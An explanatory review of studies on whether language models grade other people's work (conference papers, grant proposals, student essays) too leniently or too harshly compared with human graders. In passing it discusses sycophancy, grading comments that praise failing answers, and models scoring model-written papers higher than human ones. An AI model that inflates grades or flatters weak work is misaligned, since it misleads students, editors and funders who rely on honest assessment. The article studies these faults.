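# Leniency in language models' grading of third-party work

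## What counts as a lenient grade

Language models now mark student essays, review research papers, score grant proposals and check code. This is often third-party work, meaning work by someone other than the user or the grading model. A critic is a language model that judges such work with a grade, a verdict or written comments. The reference score is the score human graders gave the same work. A critic is lenient if its scores are higher on average than the reference scores, and severe if they are lower. Researchers have found both leniency and severity, depending on the task, the model and the quality of the work.

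In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewed 50 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. GPT-5 gave the papers a mean score of 6.8 out of 10, while human reviewers gave them 4.3. The pattern of GPT-5's scores implies that it would give about a 6 to a paper that humans scored 3, which would turn a clear rejection into a marginal acceptance.

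Several faults could produce that 6. GPT-5 might score every paper a few points higher than humans do. It might give nearly every paper a middling score, which would help weak papers and hurt strong ones. Or it might have missed the flaw that led the human graders to give a 3. These faults need different remedies, since subtracting three points from every score would correct a uniformly high scale but wouldn't help GPT-5 notice flaws. A correct score can also seem lenient if the comments beside it are very polite.

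### Shifted and narrowed scales

A straight line is enough to tell the shifted scale from the narrowed one:

critic's score = *a* + *b* × reference score + error

Here *b* is how many points the critic's score rises when the reference score rises by one, *a* is the line's value when the reference score is zero, and the error averages zero. A perfect critic has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. In the table, the first two critics are invented and the third is GPT-5 at ICLR.

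| Reference score | Shifted (*a* = 3, *b* = 1) | Narrowed (*a* = 5.4, *b* = 0.2) | GPT-5 (*a* ≈ 4.3, *b* ≈ 0.57) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| 7 | 10 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| 9 | 10 (top of the scale) | 7.2 | 9.4 |

All three give the weak paper a 6 but agree on little else. The GPT-5 line comes from four averages that Fichtl and colleagues report. Human reviewers gave accepted papers a mean of 5.18 and rejected papers 3.65, while GPT-5 gave the same groups 7.29 and 6.41. GPT-5's gap is a little over half the human gap, so *b* ≈ 0.57, and *a* follows from either pair of means. Two points can't show whether the relationship is linear, so the values far from 4 or 5 are extrapolation.

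When *b* is below 1, the line matches the reference score at *a* / (1 − *b*). The critic scores work below that point too high and work above it too low. The point is 6.75 for the narrowed critic and about 10 for GPT-5, so on this line GPT-5 has both faults, but they don't put any paper below its reference score.

The average leniency of a critic is *a* − (1 − *b*) × *m*, where *m* is the mean reference score of the pool. When *b* = 1, leniency equals *a* for any pool, but when *b* is below 1, it falls as *m* rises. The same narrowed critic is 2.2 points lenient on a pool that averages 4 and 1 point severe on a pool that averages 8. A single leniency figure therefore means little without a description of the graded work.

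In the narrowed case, called compression, the critic uses a smaller part of the scale than human graders do, and weak and strong work get similar scores. Real critics come close to the invented column. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote complete reviews of conference papers, and its ratings fell almost entirely between 6 and 7 whatever the quality of the paper. Newer models differ from one another. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared three of them on 300 ICLR papers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave higher scores than the humans did to rejected papers, ordinary acceptances and the best papers, which is roughly a shifted scale. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched the humans on the rejected papers but scored the best ones lower than the humans did.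 Either of those two would have produced a different result in the opening example.

Luck in the human scores can lower *b*. Some essays land in the bottom fifth partly because their grader was harsh that day, and any second grader, human or machine, will tend to score them higher. If only 70% of the variance in the reference scores reflects real quality, a critic that tracks quality perfectly will have *b* = 0.7. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared twelve models with human graders on 977 Brazilian exam essays. On a scale of 1,000, the models averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth and 216 below it on the strongest. To test how much of this compression was real, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays with two human raters each, sorted the essays by one rater and measured the models against the other. Compression persisted in two sets, was absent in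 one and reversed in the last.

Sharma and colleagues used a similar safeguard. They sorted papers by one human review, then compared the remaining human reviews with reviews that people had written with a model's help. The assisted reviews still had "a lower slope and higher intercept". The GPT-5 line above lacks this safeguard because the accept-or-reject decision is based on the same human scores, so its *b* of 0.57 is probably somewhat too low.

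The ends of a scale cause a related difficulty, because a wrong grade for work that deserves the lowest score can only be too high. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) asked models to score patients' drawings of a clock, a screening test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved 5. As a control, they trained an image model on the human scores. It erred towards the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. So GPT-5 does pull scores towards the middle, though less than the raw counts suggest.

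Correlation, a common measure of agreement between graders, cannot detect leniency because it stays the same when every score is raised by a constant or multiplied by the same positive number. In Sunkavalli's study, all twelve models correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points, and eleven of the twelve were more severe than the human reference. Calibration is a stricter standard that requires agreement with the reference scores in level and spread as well as ranking.

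### Missed flaws, unpriced flaws and polite comments

A low *b* can come from missed flaws, because a critic that does not find the flaws in weak work has no reason to lower the score. Planting errors in the work can distinguish this from a habit of giving middling marks, while looking at scores alone cannot. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 ICLR manuscripts and checked that a reader could detect each one. One example was a speed-up in the abstract that contradicted the results section. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reported 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check numbers and figures. They gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 to groups of papers that human reviewers had scored 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8.

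Both of those models are old by now. Stronger models can quote a wrong number in a review and barely lower the score. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) planted five wrong numbers in each of 60 recent papers and had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review them. More than nine in ten reviews quoted a planted number in their summary, weaknesses or questions, yet the score fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. A model can repeat a number without recognising it as wrong, so the count does not show how many of the errors the models noticed. No human reviewers rescored the altered papers, and perhaps five slips that the tables contradict deserve only a small penalty. But when Nguyen and Bagci also removed the experiments section and every table, the score fell by less than 10 points for all three models, which is hard to defend on any view of what evidence is worth.

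GPT-5's reviews at ICLR covered 46% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised and that Fichtl and colleagues classed as essential. Its reviews were much longer, with a median of 36 concerns against 11 in a human review, but after a correction for length GPT-5 still covered about as much as one human reviewer. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for model reviewers, reports that one system, Reviewer2, recovered 64% of the critical flaws in a pooled list, while individual human reviews recovered 31%. When systems like these give a high score, missed flaws are unlikely to be the main reason.

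Polite comments are easy to mistake for leniency. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) studied 3,041 answers to computer science questions at a Spanish university, each graded out of 10 by an instructor and three models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was almost unbiased on average, scoring 0.06 points above the instructor, while DeepSeek scored 0.55 below and Qwen 1.28 above. But where the instructor had given 0 to 2, all three models included praise in 47% to 57% of their comments, compared with 23% for the instructor. Their tone stayed positive on average, while the instructor's turned slightly negative. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) gives an example from a statistics exam, where a comment on an incorrect answer opens with "Good work". A student who reads only the comments may think the grader generous. However, Gemini's near-zero average error does not prove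 that it scored the failing answers correctly, because a grader that scores weak answers too high and strong ones too low can also average out to zero.

### Accepting and rejecting

Many critics give a verdict (accept or reject, correct or incorrect) instead of a score. A lenient critic of this kind typically has a high true positive rate, which is the share of acceptable work it accepts, and a low true negative rate, which is the share of unacceptable work it rejects.

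Overall accuracy can hide leniency. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked fourteen models to judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of them accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected under 25% of the invalid. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a model with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right 91% of the time, and one that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Accuracy depends on the base rate, the share of work that is good or bad, and both figures are high almost entirely because most of the feedback was valid.

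The straight line returns in this setting. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write the expected share of work that a critic accepts as

share accepted = (TPR + TNR − 1) × true share + (1 − TNR)

with TPR and TNR for the true positive and true negative rates. So *a* is 1 − TNR and *b* is TPR + TNR − 1. Rates of 96% and 25% give *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.21. If half of a pool is acceptable, this critic accepts about 86% of it. It overstates the quality of any pool that is less than about 95% good and understates the rest.

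### How a model comes to give a score

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text across a large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Preference training usually follows. People, or in some versions another language model, compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers fit a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly. To get a grade, a user prompts the model with the work and a scale, say 1 to 10, and the model generates a number much as it generates any other text, often after some written reasoning. Nothing in this process makes a "6" mean what ICLR reviewers mean by 6 unless the training data or the prompt happens to do so. Zhang and colleagues suggest that preference training passes on human raters' dislike of extreme scores, but they did not test the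 idea.

The wording of the prompt alone can change how leniently a model grades. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a model that gave most papers an 8 gave about 73% of them a 6 when instructed to be a tougher reviewer. A leniency figure therefore applies to a model and a prompt together.

Third-party work is a useful test of leniency because it removes the most familiar explanation, sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) identifies a user's stated opinion as a trigger for sycophancy, and *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) identifies a user's objection in a follow-up message as another. Neither trigger is present when the author is absent and the user has expressed no view of the work. Any remaining leniency must have another cause, or come from a habit of pleasing users that has extended to other people's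 work.

### What depends on the answer

How much a given fault matters depends on the decision. An upward shift of the whole scale doesn't change which applicants an admissions office picks if it takes the fifty best, but it can lead a funder that supports every proposal above a fixed mark to fund proposals that should have fallen below it. Compression harms both decisions, because a small random error can reorder scores that are close together. For code, the true negative rate matters most, because each defective change that a critic accepts may go into the product.

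At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI authors, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored every submission, and the 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more went on to human experts. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), the organisers had refined the models' instructions on past ICLR papers to raise the correlation with human scores. Correlation stays the same if every model score is too high by the same amount, but such a shift could let more papers reach 4.0.

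Developers also use critics to evaluate other models, and a low *b* makes those models' improvements look smaller than they are. With the above rates of 96% and 25%, a model that improves from 50% to 60% correct answers appears to improve by only about two points. Some developers also train new models on a critic's judgements, so work the critic wrongly accepts becomes an example for the next model to follow.

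## Research papers and funding proposals

Most of the evidence on lenient critics comes from peer review, largely because ICLR publishes the reviews and scores of rejected as well as accepted papers. Many venues release only accepted work, which would hide leniency towards weak papers. Models already write part of these reviews. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 27% of reviews at the most recent ICLR in their data contained substantial model-written text. Fichtl and colleagues note that AAAI, another large AI conference, gave every paper in its 2026 main track one model-written review.

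### Reviewers who use a model

Sharma and colleagues gathered more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They had no record of which reviewers had used a model, so they used word frequencies to estimate how much of each review resembled a model's writing. They counted a review as assisted when that share passed 15%. This puts a reviewer who had a model polish a few paragraphs in the same group as one who had it write the whole review.

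Assisted reviews at ICLR scored papers without detectable model text 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and papers with such text 0.63 points higher. The larger gap could reflect a preference for assisted papers, but if those papers are weaker on average, leniency towards weak papers would produce the same figures. To test this, Sharma and colleagues compared papers of similar quality, using the sorting method described earlier. They placed each paper in one of four groups (3 or lower, 5, 6, and 8 or higher) based on the score from one randomly chosen human review, then left that review out of the comparison. Including it would have lowered the human average in the lowest group and made the assisted reviews look more generous than they were.

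In the lowest-quality group, assisted reviews scored papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other human reviews did. The gap nearly disappeared for papers of medium and high quality. Assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest group and 2.2% of the highest, so they benefited more often from the leniency. When Sharma and colleagues looked only at papers that had received both kinds of review, the extra leniency towards assisted papers fell from 0.38 points to 0.10, and the remaining 0.10 could be due to chance.

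Half a point is a modest effect at a conference where the lowest available ratings were 1, 3 and 5. The model may not be the cause, since reviewers who turn to one may be short of time or new to the topic, and might have been more lenient anyway. The assisted reviews agreed with the conference's final decisions somewhat less often than the other reviews did (73.8% against 77.7%). Among papers with a sorting score of 5, nearly all the assisted reviews that disagreed with the decision had recommended accepting a paper that the conference rejected.

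### Reviews that models write alone

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers by itself to separate the model's effect from its user's. They gave it the conference guidelines but did not tell it to be harsh or lenient. They avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the published reviews.

GPT-4o scored ICLR 2025 papers without detectable model-written text an average of 1.62 points higher than human reviewers did. On accepted papers the difference was 0.71. Most of this leniency comes from GPT-4o giving nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. Human reviews written with a model's help show much less leniency, about a quarter of a point across all papers, so these reviewers probably don't just copy the model's score. Some may ask it for stricter comments, or use it only to write up a judgement they have already made.

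*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* measures how the leniency of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, varies with a paper's score. On 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, the model gave an average score of 6.86 and the human reviewers 5.70. ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5 received 2.48 points more from the model, while those with a human average of 7.5 received 0.34 less. Regression to the mean exaggerates this contrast, because the papers are grouped by the same human scores that the model's scores are compared with. It doesn't affect the overall gap of 1.16 points, which involves no grouping.

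GPT-5-mini graded ICLR papers leniently even though its prompt included examples of human standards. For each possible rating, the prompt contained one paper that every human reviewer had given that rating. It also instructed the model to be critical and to award a score only to papers better than the example with that score. Half of the papers still got an 8, compared with about two thirds without the examples.

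The study set a threshold of 5.0, which at least 95% of the ordinary accepted ICLR papers had passed on their human scores. GPT-5-mini scored 479 of 500 rejected papers at or above it. But reviewers at that conference could choose only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so a paper fell below the threshold only if the model gave it a 3 or a 1. Some of the rejected papers probably reached 5.0 on their human scores too. The model almost never gave a clear rejection, but it did not necessarily make 479 wrong decisions.

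In the 50-paper ICLR sample described earlier, GPT-5 ranked papers somewhat as humans did, with a correlation of 0.62 between its scores and the human averages. Fichtl and colleagues also tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Both averaged 7.9, about a point above GPT-5, and their correlations with the human scores were indistinguishable from zero. Llama gave accepted papers a mean of 8.00 and rejected papers 8.03, so no correction to the scale could make its scores useful for choosing papers.

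The human reviewers and the models used different scales, which complicates these comparisons. The humans used ICLR's 2026 scale, which allows only even numbers and places the acceptance threshold between 4 and 6. The models' prompt described a scale from 1 to 10 on which 5 was a borderline acceptance and 7 a plain "accept", which is an 8 at ICLR. For papers above the threshold, the models should therefore have given slightly lower numbers than humans with the same opinion. For clear rejections they should have given higher ones, because a clear rejection was a 3 in the prompt and is a 2 at ICLR. The mismatch cannot explain averages of 6.8 and 7.9, but it does make GPT-5's slope of 0.57 a rougher estimate. The models were also lenient even though their prompt included statistics from ICLR 2024.

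### Newer models differ

Leniency is much less consistent among models from 2026. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had three of them grade 300 papers, using the same instructions and ICLR's scale. Of these papers, 100 had been rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted as talks ("orals"), which the conference reserves for its best papers. They matched the groups by topic and removed any sign of the decision from the files. The table gives the median score in each group.

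| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human reviewers (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The gap on posters was not statistically significant for GPT-5.4 and Claude. Gemini gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8, a score that neither of the other models gave any rejected paper. None of the three gave a 0 or a 10, the ends of the scale, and none reliably scored orals above posters.

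Orals make up a third of this sample but fewer than 2% of the ICLR 2026 submissions that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez retrieved, about 61% of which were rejected. At a real conference, the harsh scores that GPT-5.4 and Claude give the best papers would therefore hardly change their average score, but Gemini's leniency towards rejected papers would affect most submissions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came much closer to human scores in another experiment. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a review process in *LLM-REVAL*, which they have since updated with newer models. Three model reviewers score a paper, a model playing the author replies, the reviewers revise their scores, and a model playing the conference's area chair adds its own score. A single model plays all the roles, and the final score is an average over the stages.

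On 100 human-written ICLR papers, GPT-5.5 gave an average score of 5.44 in this process, Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.65 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 5.69. The human scores that Li and colleagues report for the accepted and rejected papers combine to an average of 5.41. GPT-5.5 was therefore lenient by only 0.03 points, and the other two models by between 0.2 and 0.3.

OpenAI's models may have lost their leniency between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, but the experiments also used different scales, prompts and papers, and no study here ran old and new models side by side. Li and colleagues used papers whose human reviews were already public. If the models had seen those reviews in training, their scores would match human scores more closely than they would on new submissions. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez reduced this risk by choosing models whose training data ended before the 2026 submission period.

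### Which papers benefit

Leniency can also depend on who wrote a paper and what it is about, as Li and colleagues found.

Li and colleagues had a system of DeepSeek models write a paper on the topic of each human-written one. The system predicted its results instead of running experiments, and the researchers capped each claimed improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper. All three reviewing models still scored the model-written papers higher, by 0.14 to 0.33 points. Gemini and DeepSeek would have accepted 71% of them, compared with fewer than half of the human-written papers.

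Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs where the models favoured the model-written paper most strongly and asked people with graduate training in computer science to choose the better paper without knowing who had written it. These readers chose the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the model-written one 33.3%, and the rest were ties. So the models' preference was often wrong in these pairs. But these were the most extreme pairs, so the result doesn't show how often the models are wrong about an ordinary pair.

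This differs from the finding of Sharma and colleagues, who saw little extra leniency towards assisted papers after accounting for quality. An assisted paper in the conference data is usually a person's research with some model-written text, whereas models did all the work on the papers in the simulation, from idea to final text. Style may account for part of the preference. When Li and colleagues had a model rewrite 40% of the text in human papers while keeping the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

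Li and colleagues paired each paper about the failures or risks of AI systems with one that proposed a new method and had the same human score. The three models scored the papers about failures or risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than the papers they were paired with. Li and colleagues speculate that training models towards positive answers makes them mark down papers on negative subjects, but they did not test this.

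Leniency also varies by research field. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* found that GPT-5-mini came closest to human scores in areas such as reinforcement learning, and was more often too generous in theory, optimisation and the social aspects of machine learning. This may be because a model can recognise thorough experiments more easily than it can check a proof.

### Praise in the written review

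Fichtl and colleagues also counted how many reviews for the ICLR sample and for 31 *Nature Communications* papers contained at least one stock phrase of approval, such as "highly recommend", "suitable for publication" or "significant contribution". *Nature Communications* publishes its reviewers' reports but gives no scores.

| Reviewer | ICLR | *Nature Communications* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47 of 50 (94%) | 30 of 31 (97%) |
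| Qwen3-VL | 21 of 50 (42%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| GPT-5 | 16 of 50 (32%) | 3 of 31 (10%) |
| Human reviewers | 44 of 192 (23%) | 20 of 96 (21%) |

Llama praised almost everything, and one of its journal reviews ended with 64 short sentences of praise in a row. GPT-5 was much more restrained. Its ICLR reviews contained stock phrases at a rate not far from that of the human reviews, even though they averaged about 3,400 words against about 450 and so had far more chances to include one. At the journal, GPT-5 used such phrases less often than the human reviewers did, although its reviews were again longer and every paper in that sample was later published.

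GPT-5's leniency at ICLR therefore shows far more in its scores than in its wording. Its reviews list many weaknesses and express little open enthusiasm, so an editor who read only the text might be surprised by a final score of 7.

### Deciding from other people's reviews

The clearest counterexample to general leniency involves GPT-4o, the same model that gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. At ICLR, a senior researcher, the area chair, reads a paper's reviews and writes a meta-review that recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o this job for 230 papers, along with all the human reviews of each paper and an explanation of the rating scale.

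The conference had accepted 107 of these papers, or 46.5%. GPT-4o accepted 44, or 19.1%. All 44 were among the 107, so GPT-4o had a true negative rate of 100% and a true positive rate of 41%. It accepted the strongest papers and rejected most of the borderline ones that human area chairs had accepted.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model reads the scale too literally. ICLR labels an 8 "accept", but people who know the conference treat it as a very good score, and papers can get in with much lower scores. A model without this context may set the bar too high when it makes decisions. The same literal reading could lead it to give high scores as a reviewer, because it would treat them as what an acceptable paper needs.

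Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o had to find a paper's flaws itself when it was the reviewer, but was given a list of flaws written by several experts when it was the meta-reviewer. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it shows that GPT-4o is not generally reluctant to reject other people's work.

Human area chairs who used a model leaned towards acceptance instead. At equal review scores, their odds of accepting a paper were about 24% higher than those of area chairs who wrote without detectable help, so they were evidently not passing on verdicts like GPT-4o's. Perhaps people use a model more readily to write an acceptance, which mostly summarises the reviews, than to justify a rejection.

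### Funding proposals

There is much less evidence on grants because funders seldom release rejected proposals or their scores. For *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) obtained access to 2,267 applications to two British research councils, one for the social sciences (ESRC) and one for engineering and the physical sciences (EPSRC), from four funding calls in 2023. Confidentiality rules required them to work inside a secure system without internet access, so they could use only open-weight models of modest size. They tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3, along with DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B, where "32B" means 32 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training.

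Thelwall and colleagues had each model score each proposal at least five times, with small changes in the wording of the prompt, and averaged the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the human reviewers' mean was between 4.09 and 4.37, depending on the funding call. The largest Gemma model averaged 4.61 to 4.86, DeepSeek 4.97 to 5.04 and Qwen 5.09 to 5.17. These three models' scores also varied less, with standard deviations between 0.23 and 0.42, compared with 0.81 to 0.87 for the human reviewers.

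Thelwall and colleagues' table contains a few exceptions to their statement that every model had a higher mean and a lower spread than the reviewers on every call. With the shorter of two prompts, Gemma 3 12B averaged 4.36 on one EPSRC call where the reviewers averaged 4.37. On the same call, the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, had a spread of 1.59 with the longer prompt and 0.89 with both prompts combined, wider than the reviewers' 0.82. Some figures for the two smallest models are also identical across different calls, which looks like a copying error, so those rows are less reliable. These problems do not affect the pattern for the larger models.

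Every model that received both prompts gave higher average scores with the longer one, which set out the funder's assessment criteria in more detail. The difference was 0.2 to 0.4 points for the largest Gemma model. More detailed criteria therefore do not necessarily make a model grade more strictly.

The models could still rank proposals to some extent. The best setup, Gemma 3 27B with ten scores per proposal, had a mean rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. If someone chose between two random proposals by their Gemma scores, the reviewers would agree with the choice 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Thelwall and colleagues think this could help a funder identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" already uses models in a similar way, with people checking the results.

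The study tested small models that are no longer recent, so its results are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would grade. The models also saw only the vision and approach sections of each application, while the human reviewers could also judge the team, the budget and the ethics. The models could not deduct points for problems in sections they didn't see, such as an inflated budget, and this may account for some of their higher mean scores.

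### Disagreement between reviewers

Human reviewers often disagree, which could be an objection to using their scores as the standard for judging models. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* cites an experiment at NeurIPS in which two committees judged the same papers, and one would have rejected about 57% of those the other accepted. In the grant study, two reviewers' scores for the same application had an average correlation of only 0.24. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) found that experts scoring business ideas with the same written criteria differed in strictness and often barely agreed on exact scores.

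Such noise limits the correlation that any critic can reach, and therefore the slope *b*, which equals the correlation multiplied by the critic's spread and divided by the reviewers' spread. For Gemma 3 27B, *b* is roughly 0.26 × 0.30 / 0.83, or about 0.1, so when reviewers scored a proposal a full point higher, the model scored it only about a tenth of a point higher. If three reviewers correlate at 0.24 with one another, only about half of the variance in their average score reflects shared judgement, so noise alone would lower *b* to about 0.5. The further drop to 0.1 must have other causes, such as the missing sections or the model's own limits.

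Random differences between reviewers cannot explain why the models' mean score is higher than the reference mean, because harsh and generous reviews cancel out over hundreds of proposals. Even with the 50 papers that GPT-5 reviewed, chance could move the average gap by a few tenths of a point, but not by 2.5 points.

Errors that reviewers share do not cancel out, so human experts may be too strict and the models closer to the truth. Thelwall and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers are harsher on proposals in areas they know well. This could mean that experts see more flaws, or that they hold their own field to an unreasonable standard. Score data alone can't show whether experts are too strict, because leniency is defined relative to the human scores. But excessive human strictness would not explain why Llama gave accepted and rejected papers the same average. A funder that decided its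 reviewers were too strict would still have to raise its pass mark before replacing any of them with a model, because it chose the old mark with their scores in mind.

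## Student essays

In several large comparisons, most models gave student essays lower average marks than human graders did. The peer-review studies, by contrast, mostly found leniency, especially in models from before 2026.

### An audit of twelve models

Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and rules of analysis before collecting any scores, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards. One hypothesis was that models differ widely in severity. The 977 Brazilian essays were practice for ENEM, the national school-leaving exam, and the 1,400 English ones came from ASAP, a public collection of American school writing. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba scored every Portuguese essay three times. Eleven of them did the same for the English essays, because Claude Sonnet 4 was no longer available. The prompt gave the marking criteria and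 asked for scores alone, without written reasoning.

On the Portuguese essays, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient model, marking 30 points higher than the humans on a 1,000-point scale. The other eleven marked lower than the humans, by between 23 points (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite) and 189 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6). On the English essays, all eleven models gave lower scores than the trained human raters in each of the four sets. The table gives the average gap for six of the models, as a share of the scale.

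| Model | Portuguese essays | English essays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0% | −19.1% |
| Nova 2 Lite | −2.3% | −11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.6% | −21.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.7% | −31.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.7% | −17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18.9% | −18.4% |

A model's severity in Portuguese only weakly predicted its severity in English. Across all eleven models, the two severity rankings correlate at about 0.3. Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6, for example, were at opposite ends of the Portuguese ranking but nearly level in English.

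Two trained raters scored each English essay, and in every set their averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale. One unusually generous rater therefore can't explain the models' severity, although both raters may have learned the same generous standard. The human marks for the Portuguese essays are less reliable. They came from websites where students submit practice essays, and the collection does not record who graded them. If those sites mark generously, every model will look more severe than it would compared with an official examiner's marks. But stricter human marks would shift all twelve models' results by the same amount, so the 219-point gap between Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6 would remain.

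### Weak essays and strong essays

These averages pool weak and strong essays, which the models treated differently. As described earlier, Sunkavalli's check for luck in the human marks confirmed compression in only two of the four English sets. The pattern reversed in one set, which contained long narratives, and the models were most severe towards the weak essays there. Sunkavalli did not preregister this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the finding of overall severity.

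In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) compared six GPT and Llama models with human raters on two of the same ASAP sets and on 1,917 essays by university students learning English. They conclude that models raise low scores and lower high ones, but their results for the ASAP essays are harsher than that. In one set, most models gave lower scores than the human raters at most levels of quality. In the other, several models matched the human raters on the weakest essays and gave lower scores on better ones. Compression can therefore occur without leniency, when weak essays lose fewer points than strong ones. Most of the models clearly raised low scores and lowered high ones only on the learners' essays, where Llama 2 was lenient at almost every level.

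Mathew and colleagues also read the essays on which models and human raters disagreed most. The weak essays that models scored too high were usually readable but short, with little support for their claims, and the models often gave credit for addressing the question. Every essay with the top human score had at least one language error, most often in spelling, according to an automatic checker. The models tended to mention such errors in their comments and take off marks. Human raters may forgive small slips in a well-argued essay, but Mathew and colleagues note that researchers cannot test this with existing collections of essays.

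Rangel and Davalos (2026) found the same relationship with length in a larger comparison of models, *Close in Order, Off in Scale*. They gave 18 open-weight models the same prompt and the same 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of American school writing. On a scale from 1 to 6, twelve of the models graded more harshly than the human raters on average. The harshest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, averaged 0.49 points below the human raters, and the most lenient, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 0.28 above. All 18 compressed the scale. Their average score was 2.15 for essays that human raters had given a 1 and 4.00 for those given a 6.

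When Rangel and Davalos sorted the essays by length, the typical model scored the shortest fifth 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low. Random error in the human marks cannot produce this pattern, because the groups depend only on word count.

### University marking

British universities mark essays out of 100. A mark of 70 or more earns a First, the highest class, and a mark below 40 fails. For *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) collected 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose the most accurate of 27 prompts for each model (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) and tested the models on the remaining assignments, so the results show each model near its best.

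On average, all three models marked slightly lower than the human markers at all three universities, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. But they gave work that the human markers had placed below 50 an average of 11.6 points too many, and Firsts 11.9 too few. When the human mark rose by ten points, the models' marks rose by only 2.5 to 3.

A smaller study attracted more attention because its average ran the other way. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reported on work by Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays, to which human markers had given an average of 66.1. Each model worked in four ways:

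| Set-up | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria only, each essay in its own chat | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| Criteria only, all essays in one chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| Human marks supplied as examples | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| Human marks and feedback supplied | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

The headline finding fits most of these set-ups, but the +1.2 could be due to chance and the −3.6 is clearly severe. GPT-5.1 shifted by almost 11 points, from severe to lenient, when it marked the essays in a shared chat, although the essays, criteria and human marks were unchanged. Kay and colleagues speculate that the model readjusts its standard as it marks more essays, but they did not check whether its marks rose over the course of the chat.

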